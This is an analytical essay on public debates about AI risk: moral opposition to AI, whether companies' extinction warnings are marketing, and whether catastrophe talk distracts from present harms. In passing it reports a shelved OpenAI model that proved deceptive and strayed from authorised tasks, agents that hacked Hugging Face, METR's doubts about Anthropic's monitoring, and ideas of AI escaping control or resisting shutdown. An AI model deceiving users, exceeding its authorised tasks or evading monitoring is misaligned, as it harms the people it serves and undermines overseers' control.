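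The five qualities also make it hard to sort opposition into moral and pragmatic kinds. Risk and benefit helped predict how acceptable people found a use of AI, as they would if people were weighing consequences. Dishonesty and unnaturalness helped too, and someone who dislikes a use of AI for those reasons may not care how well it works. Most people's judgments probably combine moral and pragmatic concerns.

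### Whether practical reasons are excuses

The moral opponents in the surveys usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. Inzlicht thinks such people are rationalising. He describes a colleague who refuses to use AI because it consumes too much water. When shown that this is exaggerated, the colleague complains about AI's errors, and when told that AI has become much more accurate, the colleague says that the struggle of doing the work oneself is the whole point.

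The colleague may simply have three reasons. Someone can oppose the death penalty because killing is wrong, because courts convict innocent people and because the appeals are expensive. Correcting them about the cost shouldn't make them a supporter. A reasonable person would also drop the complaint about water after seeing the figures.

Inzlicht himself takes the colleague's last reason seriously. "Against Frictionless AI", a paper he wrote with two other psychologists, argues that when AI takes the effort out of thinking and writing, it could also remove what makes them worthwhile. The DTG podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* covers both this paper and the moralisation study.

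A better sign of rationalisation would be that opponents stay just as confident whenever they lose a reason. Someone who had three real reasons and has lost two ought to be less sure than before, even if they still oppose AI. Researchers could test this by asking people how strongly they oppose a use of AI, correcting one of their factual beliefs, and asking again. A survey that collects people's reasons only once can't distinguish an excuse from a real but less important reason.

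A moral opponent's practical reasons can still be true or false. If the person says that AI gets legal citations wrong, checking the citations will show whether that is so. Correcting the error rate may be worth doing for its own sake, but the surveys suggest that it will often leave the person's opposition unchanged.

### Refusing AI at a cost

People can say in a survey that no benefit would change their mind without having to act on it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues therefore invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a grading task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. Those who had moralised AI more used it less. A moralisation score one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores typically vary) higher was associated with using AI for 42% fewer items.

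This is better evidence of conviction than the survey answers, because people gave up something they could have had. It also partly answers the charge of empty absolutism. Participants had stated their moral views up to 19 months earlier, so they can't have invented them to excuse what they did in the task.

They may well have been avoiding AI before the first survey, though. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tend to accept more of its uses. Someone who has hardly used it might disapprove of it and also expect it to be bad at grading, and that low expectation could be why they avoided it. The 42% would mean more if it came from comparing people who expected equally good results from AI, because doubts about quality couldn't then explain a difference in use.

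### When moralising is justified

Inzlicht believes that people should moralise as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral judgments should respond to evidence about good and harm. He accepts that some absolute rules are needed, but warns that they can lead people badly astray. His example is that majorities in many countries condemn homosexuality, and someone who treats moral rules as beyond argument has no way to show them that they are wrong. The example is fair, but some absolute convictions have been right, such as those of the many abolitionists who would have refused to weigh the profits of slavery against its cruelty.

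Oldemburgo de Mello is more sympathetic to the moralisers. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable*, she grants that absolute opposition to AI could be a reasonable position, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI. She doesn't want critics to give up their moral views, but she objects, as the title of *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) suggests, to their withdrawal from the discussion. The moralisers have little power compared with AI companies, which have money and lobbyists and can easily dismiss a critic who has the facts wrong. She therefore asks critics to be accurate and institutions to take accurate criticism seriously.

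One reader replied that people may turn to moral language because nobody listened when they spoke in other terms. The reader's example was the Pope's warning about AI. A venture capitalist answered that government was the real danger, another commentator dismissed the Vatican as provincial, and an economist treated the warning as a play for status. None of them addressed the moral question. If this keeps happening, critics may decide that only an absolute objection is hard to recast as a lesser concern.

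The reply is plausible as an account of public argument, and the companies' critics have often had reason to feel ignored. It explains the surveys less well, since survey respondents are not trying to make an opponent listen. Psychologists tested the effects of moral language in three experiments with 4,756 Americans, using messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them less willing to compromise.

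### Opposing the use of AI and denying its danger

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured whether people oppose the use of AI, not whether they deny that it is dangerous. Inzlicht comes close to conflating the two when he says, in the announcement for Heterodox Academy, that moralisation makes a person "ignore evidence". Someone who wants AI diagnosis prohibited however many lives it saves may fully believe that it saves lives, but refuse to let that decide the matter. Someone who reflexively dismisses AI risk, by contrast, does not believe that AI is dangerous.

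People can also doubt the danger without any moral objection to AI. Inzlicht, for example, calls AI "normal technology", "despite all the hype and doom", in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay on the fiercest critics. He has also published an essay called "AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts".

Moral opponents may see more danger than other people do. Among absolute opponents of GM food, those who thought it more harmful condemned it more strongly. Myers and Everett's participants thought an immoral AI was more dangerous than a moral one. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, perceived risk helped predict how acceptable people found a use of AI. None of this evidence is about AI escaping human control, but it makes it less likely that moral opposition usually turns into complacency.

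Americans as a whole are worried about AI. Eriksson and colleagues cite a September 2025 Pew Research Center report in which a majority saw a role for AI in daily life, but people were more concerned than excited about its spread. Most wanted more control over how it is used. The polls Brian Merchant cited in his 2026 defence of the left also found more worry than enthusiasm. So the commentators who call warnings about AI a form of advertising don't seem to be expressing a common public view.

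People who worry about AI in general can still doubt particular dangers. A parent who fears that chatbots will ruin her children's education, or that her employer will replace her with one, would tell a pollster that she is concerned. She might also think that stories about AI agents taking over the world are nonsense. Researchers could test whether moral opponents are more inclined than everyone else to dismiss this danger by adding a question to the moralisation survey that asks how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

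## The argument that warnings are a sales pitch

Many of the loudest warnings that AI could escape human control come from people who build and sell it, and sceptics often give this as their reason for not believing the warnings. They argue that a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, so a company that warns about it is also boasting, and the public should treat the warning like any other advertisement.

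### From criti-hype to "doom marketing"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining mainly about academics and journalists who believed technology companies' claims about their products and then condemned the products on that basis. Software that supposedly detects emotions is one example. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses "impossible AI", meaning products that can never do what their makers claim. A campaigner who warns that office cameras will read workers' feelings has accepted the seller's claim that they can. A better warning would be that the cameras will guess wrongly and managers will act on the guesses.

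Criti-hype in this sense is a mistake about what a product can do, so nobody can identify it without checking the product. If the cameras worked, the campaigner's warning would be sensible.

People have since applied the word to the companies themselves, as well as to their critics. Vice's *Cyber: Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, suggested that people who predict ruin are usually selling something. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) calls attempts to impress investors, customers and governments with the technology's power "doom marketing".

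In *The extinction pitch* (2026), also published in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour explains why a company might keep building something it calls deadly. The argument is that if conscientious people don't build it, unscrupulous people will, so the danger becomes a reason to carry on and to ask for more money. Seymour adds that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion.

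Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, focuses on the companies' finances. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, though their business model is still speculative. Only an extraordinarily powerful technology would justify those valuations, and if AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings can be true and still help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

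Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, adds a history of false alarms. He argues that executives have announced imminent and unimaginable risks for years, so when they predict a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner". He also lists Bill Gates's forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's prediction that someone would walk on Mars within ten. These are a good reason to doubt any executive's timetable, including one for superintelligence, but they were promises rather than warnings, so they don't show that executives invent dangers. Jones believes that AI could help to build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he objects to the exaggeration partly because it makes people take those risks less seriously.

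In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes a good ethical objection, since a company that believed this about its trucks should stop selling them. It gives less support to the sales-pitch argument, because such a report wouldn't persuade anyone to buy a truck. Sceptics therefore have to explain why danger would sell AI when it doesn't sell trucks. Their best answer is that customers would pay for the planning and hacking skills that would let an AI system escape, whereas catching fire doesn't make a truck more useful.

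### GPT-2

Sceptics can trace the pattern back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the full model and released only a small version, because it worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. The press reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

In August two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had also created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in it.

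The timing doesn't show that Microsoft invested because of the warning, though it is suggestive. OpenAI had also described the staged release as an experiment in how to hold a model back, which is reasonable to practise before it is needed. The fear was more premature than foolish, since people did use later models to produce spam and fake news in bulk. Still, GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, which is a fair reason to discount OpenAI's later alarms. The episode also bears on Anthropic, because Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, later co-founded the company.

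### How much to discount a warning

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It can show how far a self-interested warning should change anyone's mind.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 90% chance that the company that made it will warn the public. If it isn't, there is still a 60% chance of a warning, because warnings attract investors. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

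If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the companies will issue 90 warnings about those and 540 about the 900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 14%. The increase is small because the company would probably have issued the warning even if the model were harmless.

If the company warns equally often whether or not there is danger, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. The listener can then ignore the warning, but has no reason to think the model is safer. The estimate falls only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, a warning would lower the estimate to about 7%.

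Warnings from AI companies would be evidence of safety if companies with dangerous models were less likely to issue them than companies with safe ones. Cigarette companies hid what they knew about cancer, and an AI company with a dangerous model might also keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while one with a dull model boasted about how frightening it was. A sceptic who makes this argument would have to show that AI companies behave this way. Sceptics usually argue only that companies would issue warnings whether or not their models were dangerous, which makes the warnings weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety.

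With the same numbers, a company's silence is also informative. Companies would stay silent about 10 of the 100 dangerous models and 360 of the 900 harmless ones, so silence lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%. Someone who thinks a company's warning tells them nothing should therefore not be reassured when the company doesn't give one.

An independent report can be much stronger evidence than the company's warning. If outside testers are eight times as likely to report danger when it exists as when it doesn't, their report of danger raises the estimate from 10% to about 47%. Together with the company's warning, it raises the estimate to about 57%, provided the testers didn't rely on the company's claims.

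All these probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. But whatever they are, a motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount what somebody says, not evidence that the claim is false. The size of the discount should depend on whether the person has raised false alarms before, whether they lose anything by giving the warning, and whether anyone else can check it.

### Coxon's resignation

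Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts about it had 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Coxon had anticipated the sales-pitch argument. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

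Coxon had given up money to say so. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that he left after four. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might gain if warnings raise the value of AI companies in general. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to make its shares more attractive.

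Coxon was probably sincere, but the weight of his warning depends on what he knew. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that competition would force it to. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. This is an informed opinion about where the industry is heading, which is weaker evidence than a leaked test result. Jones has a point when he complains that journalists passed the claims on without asking for evidence.

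Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Seymour calls this statement officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc calls it unprompted. The difference matters because a warning that a company has approved is more likely to be one it would have issued anyway. Yet Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, which a marketing department would be unlikely to say. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also judged current models, which are the ones Anthropic sells, to be low-risk.

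Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. His agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence of danger, because he has made similar claims for years and would probably have made them again whether or not the danger had grown. His plan also fits Seymour's account, in which the danger becomes the reason to continue.

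Merchant reports that other employees at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed with Coxon, but they should not be treated as independent witnesses. Colleagues read the same research and persuade each other, and some of them took the job because they already believed in the danger. If ten employees each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and their opinions were unrelated, together they would raise an estimate of 10% to more than 85%. Because their opinions are related, ten warnings may provide little more evidence than one.

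### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said Mythos could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their software before other people had similar tools. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says Anthropic's executives had "finally" scared both themselves and the corporations that license their products.

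Sceptics recalled GPT-2 and suggested that an exclusive release made the model more desirable, and that Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to offer it to everyone. To test how special Mythos was, the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they spotted many of the same flaws. This was a useful check, but AISLE had shown the models where to look, which is a large part of the work. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial motive of its own.

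The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos directly. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had nobody defending it, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in a single new version.

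The sales-pitch argument applied equally well to GPT-2 and Mythos, because both companies wanted investment and both got enormous publicity by holding a model back. Somebody who looked only at motives would have dismissed both warnings, and been roughly right about GPT-2 but wrong about Mythos. The outside tests distinguished the two cases because their results depended on what the model could do. But the tests are evidence of hacking ability, and much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would try to escape.

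### A shelved model and an outside review

OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of evidence, because the company gave up a planned release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

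A company could invent such a reason to hide a disappointing product or to look responsible. The cost was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But a business that wants AI to handle its accounts would be put off by an assistant that deceives its users, however intelligent it is. The sales-pitch argument, which works best for warnings about great power, works poorly for an admission that a model is unreliable. The shelving is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had misbehaved in tests, though not that it could have caused a catastrophe.

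In October 2026, METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

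Here the company offered reassurance and the outsiders were more doubtful. A sceptic could explain this by saying that companies exaggerate future dangers, which make their technology sound impressive, and play down present ones, which could get them sued. That theory is reasonable, but it implies that someone who ignores Anthropic's warnings because of its share price should be at least as suspicious when it says its current models are safe.

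METR's review is also more informative than a warning from a group that always warns, because METR judged the risk to be low for now. The review isn't completely independent, since METR relied on Anthropic for access to the unpublished material.

### Whether the warnings pay

If warnings are a sales technique, they should bring in money or favourable laws. Seymour is right that AI companies have become vastly more valuable while predicting disaster, but their products also improved over the same period. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and the paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people more worried about AI. One of the seven authors works at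 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the team has an interest too, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

Some warnings may help share prices more than others. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents an economic model in which people buy AI shares partly as insurance. For example, a translator who fears losing her job to AI can buy shares in the companies that would profit from it, which pushes up their price. In the model, the risk of extinction partly offsets this rise, because shares would be worth nothing to investors who had died. An executive who wanted to raise the share price would therefore do better to predict mass unemployment than human extinction. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how investors responded to any actual warning.

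Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The advertisers offered help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. When companies advertise to ordinary customers, they seem to prefer promoting convenience to warning of doom. The warnings could still be a pitch to investors and governments, who don't choose AI for such everyday help.

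Businesses don't seem to be repeating the warnings either. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 100 largest companies say publicly about AI, found that 32% acknowledged no AI risks and almost none acknowledged the risk of dangerous capabilities. This is only weak evidence about whether the warnings work as a sales pitch, since a buyer could be impressed by a warning and have no reason to repeat it.

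Sceptics make conflicting claims about regulation. Jones suspects that companies call for new rules because these would raise costs for their rivals. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that talk of doom benefits companies by weakening calls for regulation. Both could be true, of different companies or at different times. But if strict rules and the absence of rules both count as proof that the warnings were self-serving, what governments do can't test the theory. A better test would be whether the companies that warn the most also lobby for rules that would cost them more than they would cost their competitors.

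Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, and asked a court to stop them from developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the lawsuit cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Futrelle concluded from this year's alarming reports that governments should regulate aggressively. Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he thinks the idea may help the movement against the companies. Swoboda and colleagues had already argued that frightening the public is a risky business strategy because it invites regulation.

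Nobody has added up these costs and compared them with whatever the companies gain. Companies also differ in what they say about AI risk. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and wanted attention on its current problems. Meta was spending heavily on AI too, so a company can evidently sell AI without predicting catastrophe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a less convincing argument against the sales-pitch theory, which is that Musk donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of using AI risk to increase sales. The donation suggests that he was sincere at the time, but warning about a risk he sincerely believed in could still have become profitable later.

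### Sincere and mistaken

Most of these sceptics don't accuse the insiders of lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe it. He objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best how it will affect the world.

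This is a better argument than the accusation of dishonesty, and it explains Coxon's lost shares. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job building it, and it is flattering to think that one's work will decide the fate of humanity. If insiders would believe in the danger whether or not it was real, their belief is very little evidence that it is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". He no longer has an employer to promote, but he might still overrate the importance of something he helped to invent.

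But explaining why insiders might be mistaken doesn't show that they are. The explanation again brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, leaving the listener with whatever estimate the other evidence supports. The same kind of explanation applies to the sceptics' beliefs, since someone who thinks AI is overrated is unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic and may never see the evidence its staff see.

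Seymour does offer an argument that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may describe it as wanting things because this helps them predict it, but they then slip into treating the imagined goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, one common explanation of how AI could come to resist its makers is confused. But whether AI is dangerous depends on what it does, and a system without goals can still counteract what people do, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating back on after somebody opens a window. Seymour also accepts that talking about an AI's goals predicts its behaviour well in a range of tests.

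## The argument that catastrophe talk distracts from present harms

A warning about catastrophe can be sincere and still do harm if it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In June 2023, Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, published in Scientific American. The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several chief executives called for AI development to slow down.

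In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of extinction risk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious because tech CEOs spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI to generate child pornography. He cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's view that claims about extinction may create "a convenient smokescreen for the real dangers".

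Lennard explicitly sets aside what the executives believe, and a smokescreen can hide one danger whether or not there is another. Ball does also argue that the danger is exaggerated. He says that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction seems "plucked out of thin air", and that OpenAI's staff could have switched off the agents that hacked Hugging Face at any time, had they been paying attention. These are claims about the evidence, and would be equally strong or weak if the warnings had never distracted anyone. (The point about the off switch is only mildly reassuring, given that the staff weren't paying attention.)

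### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews in the popular press. Steps 1 to 3 below follow their version, which concludes that catastrophe talk distracts. Critics usually want people to talk about something else instead, and they need steps 4 and 5 to justify that.

| Step | Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it | Attention and money |
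| 1b | It leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves | Attention |
| 1c | It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks | Attention |
| 1d | It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI | Attention |
| 2 | If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today | Attention |
| 3 | So it distracts from those harms | Attention |
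| 4 | Those harms deserve the attention more | Priority |
| 5 | So people should talk less about existential risk | Priority |

The argument depends only on a contrast between harms that are happening now and harms that might happen later. It doesn't include the claim that the danger of catastrophe is unreal, though it can easily seem to, because critics tend to call present harms "real", as Lennard and Ball both do in their headlines.

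Suppose a town has a cracked dam upstream and lead in its water pipes. The mayor gives a speech about the dam every week but fixes neither the dam nor the pipes. Residents could rightly complain that the speeches distract from the lead, and the dam could still burst the next day.

In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) complains that the world has worried a great deal about AI's profound effects but done little to govern it. His list of distractions includes university ethics centres and work on the safety of AI models, which he says companies nearly always offer as an alternative to legislation. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe could agree with all of this.

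The size of the danger does matter at step 4. If the dam has a one in ten chance of bursting this year, the residents should want the mayor to fix it at least as urgently as the pipes, but if the chance is one in a million, they should want to hear about the lead instead. So critics who say present harms deserve more attention are usually assuming that catastrophe is unlikely, or that talking about it does nothing to prevent it. Either assumption may be right, but someone who has assumed that the danger is small can't then use the distraction argument as a reason to believe that it is small.

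Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the claims about attention. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but academics, politicians and charities also signed the 2023 statement that called extinction a global priority. Tobacco and energy executives were just as prominent, and they played down dangers. AI companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

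As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. California passed a law on such risks a year later, which weakens the example. They concede that catastrophe talk could cause "some" distraction. For example, removing biased and toxic text from a model's training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

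### Experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They registered the hypotheses for each study before it began, 69 in all.

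Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in subject but not in style.

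Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so the second study asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

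The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
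| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although this effect wasn't significant when the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact.

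This is good evidence that reading a frightening article about extinction doesn't make people forget about deepfakes. But five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage. People can also rate every risk as worrying, whereas an editor who fills a page with one story has to leave another out.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reads too much into the result when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential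 plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

Talk of extinction may not draw much public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

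### News space, grants and lawmakers' time

Present harms get far more news coverage than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Only 7.2% covered existential risks.

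Environmental harms appeared in only 1.9%, which gives some support to Lennard's complaint about data centres. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). Extinction stories may have displaced environmental ones, but editors' politics would also explain these figures. The small percentages are also rough, because a language model sorted the articles and, in a check, plainly miscategorised about one in seven harms. The count weights a front-page story the same as a paragraph on page 20, and it ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation.

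If extinction were displacing other worries, articles about present harms should have become scarcer once extinction was in the news. In Sweden they multiplied. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers, up to October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks and 11 as mainly about long-term ones. Both kinds became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but the short-term kind grew faster. (One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so a colleague classified it.)

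The politicians among the Swedish writers never wrote about long-term risk, and mostly didn't write about risk at all. American lawmakers also seem to focus less on risk. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), state committees on AI discussed its risks in much less depth than its benefits, and mentioned no risks in agriculture. Among politicians, promises about AI may therefore distract from present harms more than predictions of catastrophe do.

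There is little evidence on funding for AI ethics, but it doesn't suggest a collapse. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued grants for organisations that work in the field. In 2021, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased algorithms, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after extinction risk from AI first became a big news story, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Nobody knows how much the group would have received without that coverage.

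Governments have sometimes given priority to catastrophic risks. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by 2023, and Britain's summit at Bletchley Park that November concentrated on it. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits deal with global warming and leave air pollution to national governments.

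American states' AI laws mostly address present harms. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state laws on AI that year, including 67 on deepfakes. Only California and New York passed safety laws for frontier models, the most advanced kind. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen concerned companion chatbots, while only Illinois was close to a new frontier safety law. States had also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which gave them more control over how the centres are built and run. These totals don't show how much time legislators spent on each subject, and a single frontier bill can attract a lot of lobbying. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that legislators have neglected present harms because they are thinking about extinction.

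Efforts to address present harms did suffer one serious defeat. Babwah Brennen describes the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs, for example, when software rejects job applicants because of their race. Colorado replaced its pioneering 2024 law before it took effect. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that lobbies for start-ups, attributes Colorado's decision to sustained political pressure and a federal lawsuit, which the Department of Justice joined. Neither the pressure nor the lawsuit had much to do with warnings about extinction.

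### Measures that serve both kinds of harm

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that people don't have to choose, because audits, incident reporting and legal liability can reduce both present and future harms. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, is a good test of this. Like the California and New York laws before it, it requires developers of frontier models to adopt safety plans and report critical incidents to regulators. It also requires yearly outside audits, beginning in 2028. Auditors checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon might also find that it encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

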